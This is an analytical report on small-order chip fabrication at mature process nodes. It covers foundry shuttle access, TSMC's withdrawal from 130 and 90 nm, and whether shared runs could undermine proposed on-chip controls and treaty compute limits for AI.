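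Running the batch for a year at 3.3 volts would use about 12,700 kilowatt-hours, which would cost $1,900 at 15 cents each. An H100 at its peak could do the same number of operations in 29 hours for less than $2 of electricity.

The gap is also large at 64-bit precision. Sauter and colleagues measured at most 18.9 million operations per joule on Basilisk. The H100's ratings in *NeuraChip* work out to 87 billion per joule, about 4,600 times as many. Basilisk is a general-purpose processor and the H100 figure is a theoretical maximum, so two accelerators doing the same real task would probably differ less.

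The wafer.space batch is far too slow to train a large model. At 5 trillion operations a second, it would take more than 60,000 years to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

### Jobs that old nodes do well

Many useful chips need little computing power. A motor controller might measure and correct the current 20,000 times a second. A microcontroller like MLEM, running at 72 MHz, would have 3,600 clock cycles for each correction, which is plenty for a simple control program. An old process can even be an advantage, because transistors that tolerate 5 volts connect easily to sensors and switches.

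Encryption also works well at 180 nm. If Zero ASIC's AES circuit takes 12 clock cycles per 128-bit block, it can encrypt about 620 megabits a second, enough for a hundred high-definition video streams. The 130 nm AES circuit from the student competition that Mirfasihi and colleagues describe runs at a similar clock speed and would use an estimated 5.7 milliwatts. A home-made chip could therefore protect a radio link or store keys, but it could not break AES by guessing keys, which is beyond even a data centre.

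These chips can also run very small neural networks. The network on PiC-BNN recognises handwritten digits with about 102,000 one-bit weights, which take up 13 KB. It uses 1.4 nanojoules per image, so a small battery would last for years of occasional use.

For such tasks, though, a designer may not need a custom chip. *Syn2Logic* (2026) describes a digit recogniser on an ordinary FPGA that used 0.307 watts and handled 5.6 million images per joule, or about 1.7 million images a second. The paper's much higher figure for a 7 nm chip is a projection. A rule about custom manufacturing would not cover the FPGA, since the buyer configures it at home.

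### Networks fixed in logic gates

Designers can get more computing from an old node by removing the multipliers and the memory for weights. In a differentiable logic gate network, each artificial neuron is a single two-input logic gate, and the finished circuit is the trained network.

There are 16 possible functions of two bits, such as AND, OR and "always 0". Ordinary training can't choose among them directly because it works by making many tiny adjustments, and a gate can't change gradually from AND to OR. The method therefore replaces each function with a smooth version, such as *a* × *b* for AND, and starts each neuron with a weighted mixture of all 16. Training adjusts the weights, after which each neuron keeps only the function with the greatest weight. Software then replaces that function with the matching gate from the foundry's library.

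Gates differ in size, so Fieldhouse and Tang added the expected area to the quantity that training tries to reduce:

total loss = classification loss + δ × average expected area per neuron

With δ = 0.01, a digit-recognition network on SkyWater's 130 nm process shrank from 3.0 to 1.95 mm², while its accuracy fell only from 98.0% to 97.7%.

They then laid out a narrower network with 18 layers of 4,000 neurons, because wider layers needed more wiring than the process could easily provide. They estimate it could classify 41.8 million images a second at 84 milliwatts, or 2.0 nanojoules per image. That is about 75 times as fast as PiC-BNN, with slightly more energy used per image.

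Nobody has manufactured this chip, so its speed and power figures come from simulating the layout. The paper's text gives a delay of 23.9 nanoseconds and an energy of 2.0 nanojoules per image, but its comparison table gives 15 nanoseconds and 352 picojoules. The text's figures seem more reliable, because the paper's conversion to 16 nm starts from them.

The method also needs much more chip area as the task gets harder. For CIFAR-10, a standard test with small colour pictures in ten categories, the gates alone took up 9.6 mm², and the network was right only 59% of the time. By Zero ASIC's figures, the AES circuit is about 4.5 times as large at GlobalFoundries' 180 nm as at SkyWater's 130 nm. At that ratio, the picture network would need 43 mm², more than three times the area inside a full wafer.space place. A billion gates of the same average size would need about 7,500 mm² even at 130 nm,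 or nearly nine full exposure fields.

A network fixed this way can't be retrained, so correcting a mistake requires another fabrication run. That may be acceptable for a sensor that always detects the same thing. For a language model, the design in *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* needs a private mask set at 28 nm, which only a well-funded organisation could afford.

### What each kind of designer can do

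A hobbyist with a quarter slot at wafer.space has 1.7 mm² inside the standard pad ring, or about 30,000 gates. Zero ASIC's AES circuit would fit, and so would PicoRV32, a small open-source processor that takes up 0.97 mm². Circuits of this size are good for controlling machines, handling sensors and protecting data, but they are far too limited to run even a small language model.

At 65, 28 or 16 nm, a university group can build accelerators that perform billions or trillions of operations a second. It can run small networks on them and test new designs, but it can't train or serve large models. Going further is expensive. ETH's most ambitious chip, Occamy, has two 12 nm dies of 73 mm² each, 432 cores and 32 GB of fast memory, and peaks at 768 billion 64-bit operations a second, or 3% of the H100's rating. At GlobalFoundries' 2026 price for shared runs, a place for one of these dies would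 cost €2.0 million.

A small firm can get thousands of 180 nm chips to sell for control, sensing or security. At 28 nm, it can afford perhaps a hundred prototypes, each performing a few trillion operations a second, which is enough for small neural networks in cameras or microphones. ResNet-18, a common network for recognising images, has about 12 million weights. At one byte per weight, it would need twice the memory that a 10 mm² chip could hold, so even this modest task needs external memory.

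A well-funded organisation with its own 28 nm masks can get much more computing power. A 300 mm wafer fits 177 complete dies the size of Google's TPU. If 70% worked, one wafer would supply 124 chips with a combined peak of 11,400 trillion operations a second, more than seven H100s. Once the organisation has paid for its masks, this computing power is cheap, at $4,500 a wafer.

Chips like these can run many trained models, but the first TPU would run a large language model slowly because it read its external memory at only 34 gigabytes a second. They also use about four times as much electricity per operation as an H100. Matching the 10²⁰ operations a second in the revoked US order would take 1.1 million of these chips, with a combined power rating of about 80 megawatts before cooling. Making them would take nearly 9,000 wafers, which would cost about $40 million.

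## Which foundries still accept small orders on mature nodes

These estimates assume that a foundry will make the chip. A designer with enough money and a finished layout can still be turned away, because each foundry decides which of its processes stay open to new designs. In June 2026, TSMC's customers learned that it would stop accepting new 130 nm and 90 nm designs at the end of September.

### TSMC's withdrawal from 130 nm and 90 nm

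TSMC reduced access in steps. Malisse's (2023) slides for Europractice include the note "180 stopped", which apparently refers to TSMC's shared runs at 180 nm. Muse still listed a price for that node in April 2025, so the runs may have continued for other brokers.

Europractice next cut its 2026 TSMC 130 nm runs from three to one. In October 2025, it had scheduled them for April, August and November, but on 12 January it replaced all three with a single run in June. The deadline for reserving a place on the April run had passed three weeks earlier, and the change delayed those customers' tapeout by seven weeks. Teams aiming for November had to finish their designs more than five months earlier than planned. The number of runs at TSMC's other nodes stayed the same.

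*130 nm status for CALOROC-EICROC fabrication* (Dulucq, 2026) reports that on 20 March, users of CERN and imec, which both give researchers access to TSMC, heard that the phase-out would take several years and would not affect private runs. In early June, imec relayed a much shorter timetable. Until 30 September, TSMC would accept new designs and changes to existing masks at Fab 14 but not at Fab 12. After that, it would accept neither at any factory. The decision covers every version of the 130 nm and 90 nm processes, but TSMC continues to make existing products.

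This deadline left designers on the last shared runs almost no chance of a second attempt. The June run at 130 nm was due to ship on 3 August, which left 58 days to find a fault, correct it and pay for a private mask set. The year's only 90 nm run was due to ship on 23 October, three weeks after the deadline, so even a perfect prototype from it could not go into volume production at TSMC, which would require a new mask set.

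CERN's description, which OMEGA quotes from a message of 26 June, is a little softer. According to CERN, TSMC was moving its older production into one factory and would gradually limit new designs that needed extra capacity. A research group that orders a few wafers needs hardly any capacity, so this wording seemed to allow exceptions. In mid-July, imec staff were in Taiwan to negotiate, and Dulucq reported that 130 nm might be available at another factory, Fab 6.

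There seems to be no public record of whether TSMC agreed or accepted any new 130 nm design after September. CERN had told its users to assume the worst. Fab 6 might not have been a lasting solution anyway. It processes 200 mm wafers, and TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Cuts 28nm Output by Over 25% Since Early 2026* (2026) cites a Taiwanese newspaper report that TSMC is expected to transfer about 80% of its 200 mm capacity to its affiliate Vanguard (VIS) over the next few years.

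### Why TSMC is giving up mature capacity

TSMC has more profitable uses for some of its mature-node factory space. In *TSMC to Cut Fab14 Mature-Node Capacity by 15%-20%*, Lai (2026), an analyst at the research firm Counterpoint, expects TSMC to complete the cut by 2028. Lai explains that the older production lines were underused and that TSMC wanted to expand advanced packaging, which joins several chips in one package.

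These packages often contain an interposer, a piece of silicon whose wiring connects the chips on top of it. The wires are coarse enough to make on mature-node equipment, so the boom in AI chips also creates demand for that equipment. *TSMC-GF deal moves mature nodes into AI packaging* (Liang, 2026) describes a fast-growing market for this work. GlobalFoundries has entered that market with a five-year, $2 billion agreement to supply TSMC, and plans to increase interposer production in New York from the first half of 2028, according to *GlobalFoundries rallies after US$2bn TSMC deal* (Taipei Times, 2026).

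TSMC is reportedly reducing 28 nm production too, from about 200,000 wafers a month early in 2026 to 150,000 in June, according to supply-chain sources cited by TrendForce. TSMC is converting its main 28 nm factory to 4 nm, using more of the remaining 28 nm capacity for interposers and steering customers towards 12 nm. When asked about the cut, TSMC said that its strategy for mature nodes had not changed and that it would keep concentrating on higher-value and strategic markets (TechNews' *傳縮減 28 奈米產能，台積電：成熟製程策略不變* (2026)), a reply that is compatible with the reported figures.

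The closures began with the oldest equipment. In August 2025, TSMC said it would end production on 6-inch (150 mm) wafers within two years and continue consolidating its 200 mm production (Lee, *TSMC to phase out 6-inch wafer production over two years*, Reuters). TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Phases Out Legacy Production* (2025) identifies one 150 mm factory and one 200 mm factory that will close by the end of 2027.

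Lai's point about idle machines no longer applies to the wider market. According to TrendForce figures published by I-Connect007, the ten largest foundries are using nearly 90% of their 200 mm capacity in 2026, up from around 80% in 2025, mainly because AI servers need many power-management chips. *Mature-node chip scramble may persist through 2028* (Liu, 2026) reports that chip designers expect this shortage to outlast the one after the COVID-19 pandemic.

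TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said in July that the company's mature-node expansion would be limited and mainly in Japan and Germany (Liu, 2026, *TSMC limits mature-node expansion and eases pressure on PMIC suppliers*). TSMC has also notified several design companies of higher prices from January 2027, according to Taiwanese reports cited in TechNode's *TSMC to raise mature-node foundry prices starting January 2027* (2026).

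Shared runs use almost none of this capacity. If each of TSMC's eight 28 nm runs in 2026 took a lot of 25 wafers, they would use 200 wafers in total, while TSMC still starts about 150,000 a month at that node. Cancelling them would free very little capacity, so a foundry that cancels a shuttle is more likely trying to avoid new products at that node, which could take up capacity for years if they reached volume production.

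The order of events at 130 nm fits this explanation, since TSMC cut the shuttles first, then private runs for new designs, but has kept existing production going. Its offers at newer nodes also fit. *Looking beyond 28nm CMOS* (Kloukinas, 2026), a talk from CERN, describes a foundry, evidently TSMC, that is pushing its more than 500 customers towards processes with fin-shaped transistors. Universities can buy 4 mm² at 16 nm for €60,000 through a special programme. That works out at €15,000 per mm², about half the standard mini@sic price. They can also get 2 mm² at 7 nm for €50,000.

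### A physics project without a process

The Electron–Ion Collider, a particle accelerator planned at Brookhaven National Laboratory, needs custom chips to read its detectors. OMEGA and its partners had been designing two of them, CALOROC and EICROC, for TSMC's 130 nm process.

The EICROC team's first setback was a change of factory. In April, Arveuf, Bonnard and colleagues (2026), in *EICROC monthly*, expected TSMC to make the final prototype at Fab 14 in early 2027, and expected to have to repeat their radiation tests. Chips from Fab 12 tolerate more than 100 million rad, while Dulucq gives 100,000 to 200,000 rad for chips from Fab 14. Both factories make the same node for TSMC, but the radiation tolerance of their chips differs by a factor of at least 500.

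In June, the team learned that Fab 14 would close to new designs as well. *EICROC update* (2026) reports that corrected layouts for four earlier chips had already gone to TSMC, but engineers were still writing the RTL for the final prototype. The next CALOROC was due for manufacture in March 2027, five months after the deadline. CALOROC's first engineering run had produced only 28 chips of each version.

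The table gives the alternatives that Dulucq and OMEGA considered in July.

| Process | Expected delay | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC 65 nm | About 12 months | Many ready-made circuit blocks, high radiation tolerance | Engineering run costs 2.5 times as much, and TSMC might close this node too |
| UMC 110 nm | About 18 months | Apparently no dearer than TSMC's 130 nm, and may stay open longer | Few ready-made blocks |
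| VIS 130 nm | Unknown | Should match TSMC's process | No date for the transfer of equipment |
| GlobalFoundries 130 nm | Not given | CERN offers it again after dropping it in 2014 | Lower radiation tolerance, no solder bumps for attaching the chip |

VIS plans to buy 300 mm equipment from TSMC for processes from 130 nm to 40 nm at its new factory in Singapore, according to a Counterpoint passage that OMEGA quotes. The purchase might eventually bring the process back under another company's name, but OMEGA considered the schedule too risky and preferred UMC's 110 nm and TSMC's 65 nm.

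The circuit diagrams need few changes for a new process, so the engineers could keep working on them and aim to finish in October. The layout and the analog blocks are harder to move, which is why the delay depends so much on the supply of ready-made blocks. Counting from March 2027, manufacture would begin around March 2028 at 65 nm or September 2028 at 110 nm. An engineering run at 65 nm would cost about $450,000 more, and the project's research funding assumed 130 nm prices. The project might be able to afford 65 nm if it is recognized as a French priority project, a decision the team expected to hear at the end of 2026.

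A small firm would find such a delay harder to survive. Two engineers at $150,000 a year each would cost $300,000 over 12 months or $450,000 over 18, and the firm would have no new chip to sell in the meantime. Physicists have public money and long schedules, but long schedules also make it more likely that a process will close before the chip is ready. Kloukinas puts the time from specification to tapeout at three to five years, and recommends 28 nm as the main choice for particle physics, with 22 nm as a backup.

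### Who still sells shared runs

Several foundries still offer 130 nm and nearby nodes after TSMC's withdrawal. Europractice's 2026 list has five dates for UMC's 110 nm process, the closest substitute for many digital designs. Most prototypes need only one of UMC's standard 5 mm by 5 mm blocks, which costs €24,300. IHP and STMicroelectronics offer 130 nm processes for general-purpose circuits.

Some of the other 130 nm processes are specialised. GlobalFoundries' BCDlite is for power electronics, and X-FAB's process is for radio circuits built on a layer of insulator. A designer can put ordinary logic on either, but would pay for features the design doesn't use. X-FAB offers more at 180 nm, with 13 shuttle dates across four processes.

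Tower, an Israeli foundry, isn't on Europractice's list but runs its own shuttles. Its March schedule (Tower Semiconductor, 2026) includes 180 nm runs in Israel, the United States and Japan, and 65 nm runs in Japan. One American run closes on 6 October 2026 and apparently delivers 27 weeks later, on 15 April 2027. Tower considers requests for shared places at 130 nm in its Israeli factory as they arise.

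LaPedus reports in *Foundryecosystem Report* that another Taiwanese foundry, Powerchip, has handed over its entire Tongluo factory to the American memory company Micron, which will use the 300 mm cleanroom to make advanced memory.

The open design kits depend on even fewer factories, apparently one for each of the three kits. SkyWater makes SKY130 at one site in Minnesota, and IHP has a single factory in Frankfurt (Oder). GlobalFoundries has factories on three continents but probably makes the process behind GF180MCU only in Singapore. If one of these factories stopped taking small orders, people could still design with its kit, but nobody would make their chips.

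Digital designs could move to another open process design kit, as Tiny Tapeout's did after efabless closed, but analog designs could not move as easily. Experience at Fab 12 and Fab 14 suggests that even moving to a second factory running the same process might require new tests.

IonQ, an American quantum computing company, planned to buy SkyWater. As owner, it might want more of the factory's time for its own chips, although outside customers would still help pay for the equipment. Tiny Tapeout, ChipFoundry and Cadence all rely on SkyWater for their 130 nm runs, so a change in its policy would affect all three.

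### Where access is widening and narrowing

Access has widened at 180 nm, narrowed between 130 nm and 90 nm, and changed little from 65 nm to 22 nm. The table shows how many runs TSMC has on Europractice's 2026 calendar.

| Node | TSMC runs in 2026 | Other foundries with shared runs | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 nm | None through Europractice | GlobalFoundries, UMC, X-FAB, ams OSRAM, Tower | Wider, mainly because of wafer.space |
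| 130–110 nm | 1, then closed to new designs | UMC, IHP, X-FAB, STMicroelectronics, GlobalFoundries, SkyWater | Narrower, with several substitutes |
| 90 nm | 1, then closed to new designs | STMicroelectronics | Much narrower |
| 65–55 nm | 8 | UMC, GlobalFoundries, Tower | Steady |
| 40 nm | 9 | UMC, USJC | Steady |
| 28–22 nm | 16 | GlobalFoundries, UMC, STMicroelectronics | Steady for prototypes, tighter for production |

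A firm considering 28 nm should therefore check future production capacity as well as the shuttle calendar. It can still get a prototype, but TSMC's shrinking capacity may make it harder to order a few hundred production wafers two years later. TrendForce names UMC as the likely long-term alternative. Moving to TSMC's 12 nm process instead would raise mask costs and subject the chip to the US foundry rule for 16 nm and below.

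The 65 nm runs look secure for 2026, but OMEGA's slides suggest that TSMC's processes from 90 nm to 40 nm have the same profitability problem as 130 nm. If TSMC withdraws from 65 nm, the effect would be larger than at 90 nm, since it held seven 65 nm runs in 2026. Malisse described 65 nm as a "highrunner" as early as 2023.

Prospects also differ by region. Europe has factories belonging to X-FAB, IHP and STMicroelectronics. It also has the broker Europractice, which more than 600 universities, research institutes and spin-outs use each year, according to imec's *Europractice 2.0 secures EU funding until September 2028*. That funding keeps the broker open but doesn't oblige any foundry to keep a process available. American designers have SkyWater, GlobalFoundries and Tower, and MOSIS 2.0 now gives them a route from prototype to production. In Canada, the research network CMC offers TSMC's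 65 nm shuttles only to account holders whom TSMC has approved, according to CMC's *TSMC 65 nm LP CMOS Process Technology*. In Taiwan, UMC is now the main alternative to TSMC for a small designer at a mature node.

Chinese foundries could offset some of these losses, because they have been adding mature-node capacity while TSMC reduces its own. According to the TrendForce analysis in I-Connect007, Chinese suppliers are already benefiting indirectly as Taiwanese foundries move capacity at 90 nm and above from high-voltage chips to power-related ones.

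It is much less clear how far this helps a small foreign customer. SMIC and Hua Hong, the two largest Chinese foundries, both run shuttles, but Europractice lists neither. VLSIShuttle, an anonymous reseller, advertises shared runs from 180 nm to 28 nm and lists SMIC, TSMC, GlobalFoundries and UMC among its partners. The advertisement is weak evidence of open access because it doesn't establish whether SMIC would accept a foreign hobbyist's design, at what price, or with what paperwork.

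## Whether small-run access undermines required on-chip controls

As long as any foundry sells shared runs, someone can have a chip made without an on-chip control. Whether that matters depends on which chips a rule covers and how much computing it restricts.

### Which chips the proposals cover

Most published proposals concern large data centres. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a way to check who is training large AI models. Each data-centre chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in its memory. The owner would record every training run, and inspectors would check whether the snapshots on a random sample of chips matched those records. Governments would also track each chip from the factory to its owner. Shavit considered this feasible because fewer than two dozen factories could make chips at 14 nm or below in 2023. The system leaves out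 personal computers because policing them would mean surveilling individual citizens, which Shavit calls ethically unacceptable.

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes a stronger control, a security module in every high-performance data-centre AI chip that would stop the chip from working unless it had up-to-date firmware and, where required, a current licence. CNAS sees a case for limited mechanisms on consumer graphics chips only if the United States starts to control their export.

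The research institute RAND published a paper by Kulp and colleagues the same month. Its abstract, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, describes two mechanisms that could limit the use of high-performance chips designed in the United States. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting thousands of small security blocks into each future AI chip so that an attacker could not defeat the control at a single point. O'Gara and colleagues describe a limit on how many AI chips an owner can connect.

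*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a later RAND paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), covers only activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. Checking smaller activities would require more precise methods and more intrusion into ordinary computers.

The Chip Security Act has come closer to becoming law. According to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports it, Huizenga introduced the House bill in May 2025 with the Democrat Bill Foster as co-lead. One version, summarised in PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, would give companies 180 days to add location verification to exported chips. The Commerce Department would then study further mechanisms, such as tamper protection, and could require them later.

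The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version by voice vote on 26 March 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports. This version is looser, since the text quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) gives the Commerce Department a year to act and accepts periodic site inspections as a "chip security mechanism". If the department chose that option, a company could comply without changing its chips.

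In July, Office of Senator Banks' *Tech* (2026) carried a report that the Senate's annual defence bill would include the Act. The Act was still one of three chip bills under consideration on 13 November, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 18 November, Rehman wrote that negotiations were continuing and expected the final text in December. The Semiconductor Industry Association has called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them.

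None of the research proposals above covers a hobbyist's 180 nm microcontroller, and Huizenga's amendment excludes chips not meant for data centres. Two other proposals go further.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a treaty drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. The treaty would also monitor chip factories and restrict research into better AI chips. It would rely on inspectors at first, because Scher and colleagues expect robust on-chip controls to take another two to five years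 to develop.

The draft is ambiguous about mature nodes. It defines advanced chips as those made at 28 nm or newer and AI chips as a subset of these, so an accelerator made at 65 nm would not count as an AI chip. But according to the accompanying notes, a group's total computing power is what matters, and any group above the limit needs monitoring if it could train or run AI. Negotiators would have to decide which reading applies.

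Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) adds an adjustable limit on computing. Hardware would report its computing use to an international agency, which could lower the limit as algorithms improved.

### Why small runs look like a gap

Proposals to require on-chip controls work best when a few companies design and make the chips. Shared runs are cheap and open to many designers, who can work anonymously with an open process design kit until they place an order. The usual customer checks don't require a design to include an on-chip control. AI agents are also reducing the skilled work needed to produce a layout.

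An authority would have trouble finding the omission afterwards. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to check that a factory has made the intended chip and finds that no single technique provides enough protection. Baker and colleagues list as unsolved the related problem of checking whether a scan of a chip's layout matches its source code.

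Open publication could widen the gap. If one team published a working accelerator design without a licence check, others could order copies without repeating the design work. A strict rule might also create demand for chips without the check. Few people have a reason to make an AI chip while they can buy a better one, but some might if every chip on sale needed a licence.

All of this establishes that people could make uncontrolled chips. A rule about large-scale AI fails only if they could make enough of them.

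### What it would cost to reach the treaty limit

Scher and colleagues set their limit at 16 "H100-equivalents". Each is worth 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, the speed of the SXM version of the H100, which is faster than the plug-in version. To compare chips that use numbers of different lengths, the draft uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

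One H100 scores 989 × 16 = 15,824, and sixteen score 253,184. For chips that use 8-bit numbers, the limit is therefore about 31,600 trillion operations a second. The number of orders a buyer would need is

orders = 253,184 ÷ (8 × peak speed of one order, in trillions of 8-bit operations per second)

The next table applies this to the estimated computing power of shared-run chips and of a 28 nm chip similar to Google's first TPU. The assumed costs are $2.5 million for a 28 nm mask set and $4,500 per wafer.

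| Source of chips | Peak speed, 8-bit operations/s | Needed to reach the limit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| wafer.space, 180 nm, 900 working dies for $8,000 | 5 trillion | about 6,300 orders | $51 million |
| Muse, 28 nm, 100 dies of 10 mm² for $138,000 | 450 trillion | 71 orders | $9.8 million |
| Private masks, 28 nm, one wafer of TPU-sized chips | 11,400 trillion | 3 wafers | $2.5 million |
| H100s at their 2025 price | 1,979 trillion each | 16 chips | $500,000 |

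Making the chips at 180 nm is impractical. They would fill about 176 complete wafer.space runs, which would take nearly 90 years at two runs a year, and they would draw about 9 megawatts.

At 28 nm, chips from shared runs would cost about twenty times as much as the H100s. That excludes packaging, circuit boards, external memory, a network and design, which alone would add at least $1.25 million on the earlier estimates. Limited memory and slow links would also keep the chips well below their peak speed. The price of unlicensed computing would therefore have to rise at least twentyfold before using shared runs made financial sense.

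The high price depends partly on foundries limiting how many extra dies a customer can buy. If a broker instead supplied more wafers from the same shared masks at $4,500 each, with 100 of the customer's dies on every wafer, another 70 wafers would cost $315,000. Including the first order, the total would be $453,000, slightly less than the price of the H100s. An exemption for shared runs would therefore need to exclude large repeat orders.

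Training times also show the difference in scale. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations, the level at which training requires approval, and about two years to reach 10²⁴, the level at which it is banned. At the same efficiency, a wafer.space batch would need about 127 years to reach the lower level. The 100 dies from Muse would need about 17 months to reach it and about 140 years to reach the higher level. Half of peak speed is a generous assumption for the wafer.space and Muse chips because they have so little memory.

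A small firm wouldn't need custom chips for computing on this scale. The draft treaty lets people keep up to 16 H100s outside declared facilities, provided they don't combine them into larger groups or use them for banned training. For the price of one Muse order, a firm could have bought four H100s in 2025, which would have given it nearly 18 times the computing power with no design work.

Unregistered H100s are a bigger weakness than shuttle chips. Under the draft, governments need only make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales and detect new groups of chips. Shavit points out that companies had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might not be able to find them all.

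Shuttle access therefore does little to undermine rules aimed at data centres. But a 28 nm engineering run of six wafers could produce TPU-sized chips with a combined peak speed of about 35 H100s, more than twice the treaty limit. These chips would be poor at training because of their slow external memory and 8-bit integer arithmetic. A newer design could avoid some of these problems, but would cost more to develop.

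The proposals also differ most at 28 nm. The MIRI draft classes 28 nm chips as advanced, but Shavit's count of factories stops at 14 nm, and the US foundry rule does not cover ordinary 28 nm chips.

### When the answer changes

If a law required controls in every computing device, even one slow microcontroller without them would violate it. The first wafer.space run included a processor that can run Linux, so one $8,000 order could supply hundreds of small computers without the required controls. Chips made on old nodes can also encrypt data at useful speeds, which would matter if the law was meant to control private communication.

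Small runs would undermine a law requiring on-chip controls, but so would FPGAs and the billions of devices already in use. Shavit rejects controls on personal computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor these computers and consider it morally undesirable to try.

More efficient algorithms would bring the danger closer even under a rule limited to AI. Scher and colleagues cite a historical estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a smaller system would match what the full 16 H100s could do with 2025 algorithms after

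years = ln(limit ÷ the system's computing power) ÷ ln 3

A single H100 would reach that point in about 2.5 years, a Muse order of 100 dies in about 3.9 years and a wafer.space batch in about eight years. Progress can also come in jumps. In the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, the transformer, the design behind most language models, accounts for a 7.2-fold reduction, or nearly two years' progress.

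These dates are rough, and the formula ignores the small chips' lack of memory, but their order suggests that ordinary AI chips would become a problem before custom ones. An authority could respond by lowering the limit, as *Keep the Future Human* suggests, but smaller groups of chips are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres with about 10,000 H100s, but expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. They therefore propose restricting research on algorithms as well as hardware, which is much more intrusive than checking shuttle customers.

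Running a model takes far less computing than training it. Shavit notes that people can copy a trained model undetected and run it on consumer graphics chips. Baker and colleagues write that a frontier model might be dangerous even when used on a small scale. Consumer chips would therefore leave a large gap in a rule against running certain models, and shared-run chips would add little to it.

A state could do much more than a small firm. It could pay for its own masks and might control a factory, and China has been adding capacity at mature nodes. Once the state had a working 28 nm design, a lot of 25 wafers would cost about $112,500, and its chips would together have the peak speed of roughly 144 H100s. A shared run would be useful only for testing parts of the design cheaply first, and a state with its own factory could do that without a foreign broker.

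Restricting student shuttles would do almost nothing to stop such a project. Scher and colleagues propose looking for it by monitoring factories and tracking equipment, with help from inspections, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. Old chips would make a large secret data centre somewhat easier to find, because they need about four times as much electricity for the same work.

### A required control block

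Governments could still regulate shared runs. The strictest option would be to require a frame like efabless's Caravel around every customer's circuit, with a control block built into the frame. Customers would not have to design the control themselves, and an authority could study one standard block instead of hundreds of different ones.

The security block that Ansari describes would need about 10,000 logic gates, and its size would matter most on old nodes. At 28 nm, it would take up less than a thousandth of a 10 mm² chip. At 180 nm, it would take up about 0.6 mm². That is under 5% of the area inside a full wafer.space slot, but about a third of the area inside a quarter slot, the size a hobbyist is most likely to buy. On Tiny Tapeout, giving each design its own block would take ten tiles per design, so the designs would have to share one block.

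A licence for an individual chip also requires each die to have its own identity. Masks print the same pattern on every die, so the manufacturer would have to add a number or key to each die afterwards. Someone would have to issue licences for as long as people used the chips. If the issuer closed, as efabless did, a university's chips might stop working.

A mistake in a compulsory licence check would affect many projects at once, as Caravel's timing fault did, and could disable every design on a run. Even leading chip companies would need a long time to make such controls secure enough, so the work would be a heavy burden for a shuttle operator. Cadence and wafer.space don't use a compulsory frame, so they would have to redesign their services.

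A compulsory block would interfere with open hardware too. Open-source licences normally let people modify a design and make their own version, but the law would stop them from removing this block. The requirement would also add work and risk for a class building a simple processor, even though that chip poses no danger in a data centre.

### Open designs as a source of security

Several supporters of on-chip controls want the security circuits to be public. Shavit recommends open-source hardware for the part of a chip that stores its keys and checks its firmware, because rival governments could then look for back doors. In *Interim Report*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) want controls on AI chips to be fully open to inspection so that all parties can trust them. Baker and colleagues call for well-tested open designs for secure start-up and protection against tampering.

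The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that the location checks required by the Chip Security Act could create new weaknesses in the chips they are supposed to protect. Public designs would let outside researchers look for such weaknesses before they were built into millions of chips.

Shared runs could help researchers develop on-chip controls. A research group can build a security circuit cheaply, publish it and invite others to attack the finished chip. CNAS recommends that universities and commercial laboratories do some of the development outside the large chip companies, and suggests a public prize for finding vulnerabilities. Expensive restrictions on shuttles could therefore slow research on the controls.

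Open designs make a control easier to trust, but a published layout doesn't prove that the factory made the same circuit. Ilhan and colleagues recommend several layers of checks because each one can fail. Publishing a design also doesn't stop someone from removing the control from a copy and having that copy manufactured. An authority still has to know which chips need a control.

### Exemptions, reports and thresholds

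The simplest policy would exempt small runs completely. It would put no burden on classes, researchers or open-source projects, and governments wouldn't have to process thousands of reports on tiny circuits. But "small" is hard to define. An exemption for orders of up to six wafers would include the 28 nm engineering run with the combined peak speed of 35 H100s. If the exemption covered only shuttle customers, governments would have to count each customer's repeat orders together.

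Extending the foundries' quarterly reports to brokers and to 28 nm would let an authority add up a customer's repeat orders from different sellers without seeing the circuits. This would cost universities little if each class counted as one customer. But start-ups' orders might reveal their plans, and brokers would pass on the cost of the paperwork. Nearly all reports on 130 nm and 180 nm orders would be useless to an authority concerned with AI.

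A computing threshold would avoid most of that waste. The seller could estimate an order's maximum computing power from the node, the die area and the number of dies, again without examining the design. The table compares four orders, assuming that multipliers fill a quarter of each die on the shared runs.

| Order | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 1,000 wafer.space dies at 180 nm, 900 working | 0.0025 |
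| 100 dies of 10 mm² at 28 nm | 0.23 |
| 100 dies of 10 mm² at 16 nm | 0.67 |
| Engineering run of six wafers at 28 nm, TPU-sized chips | 35 |

A threshold of one H100-equivalent would separate these shared runs from the engineering run. It would be simple for teaching, since an ordinary class would never come near it. However, a cautious authority might assume that multipliers filled the whole die. The 28 nm order would then count as 0.9 H100-equivalents and the 16 nm order as 2.7, so a university testing a radio or sensor at 16 nm would have to show that its chip was not filled with multipliers.

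The threshold would also need regular revision. If it fell by a factor of three each year to match improvements in algorithms, the 28 nm order would exceed it after about 16 months, even on the less cautious estimate. The wafer.space batch would stay below it for more than five years.

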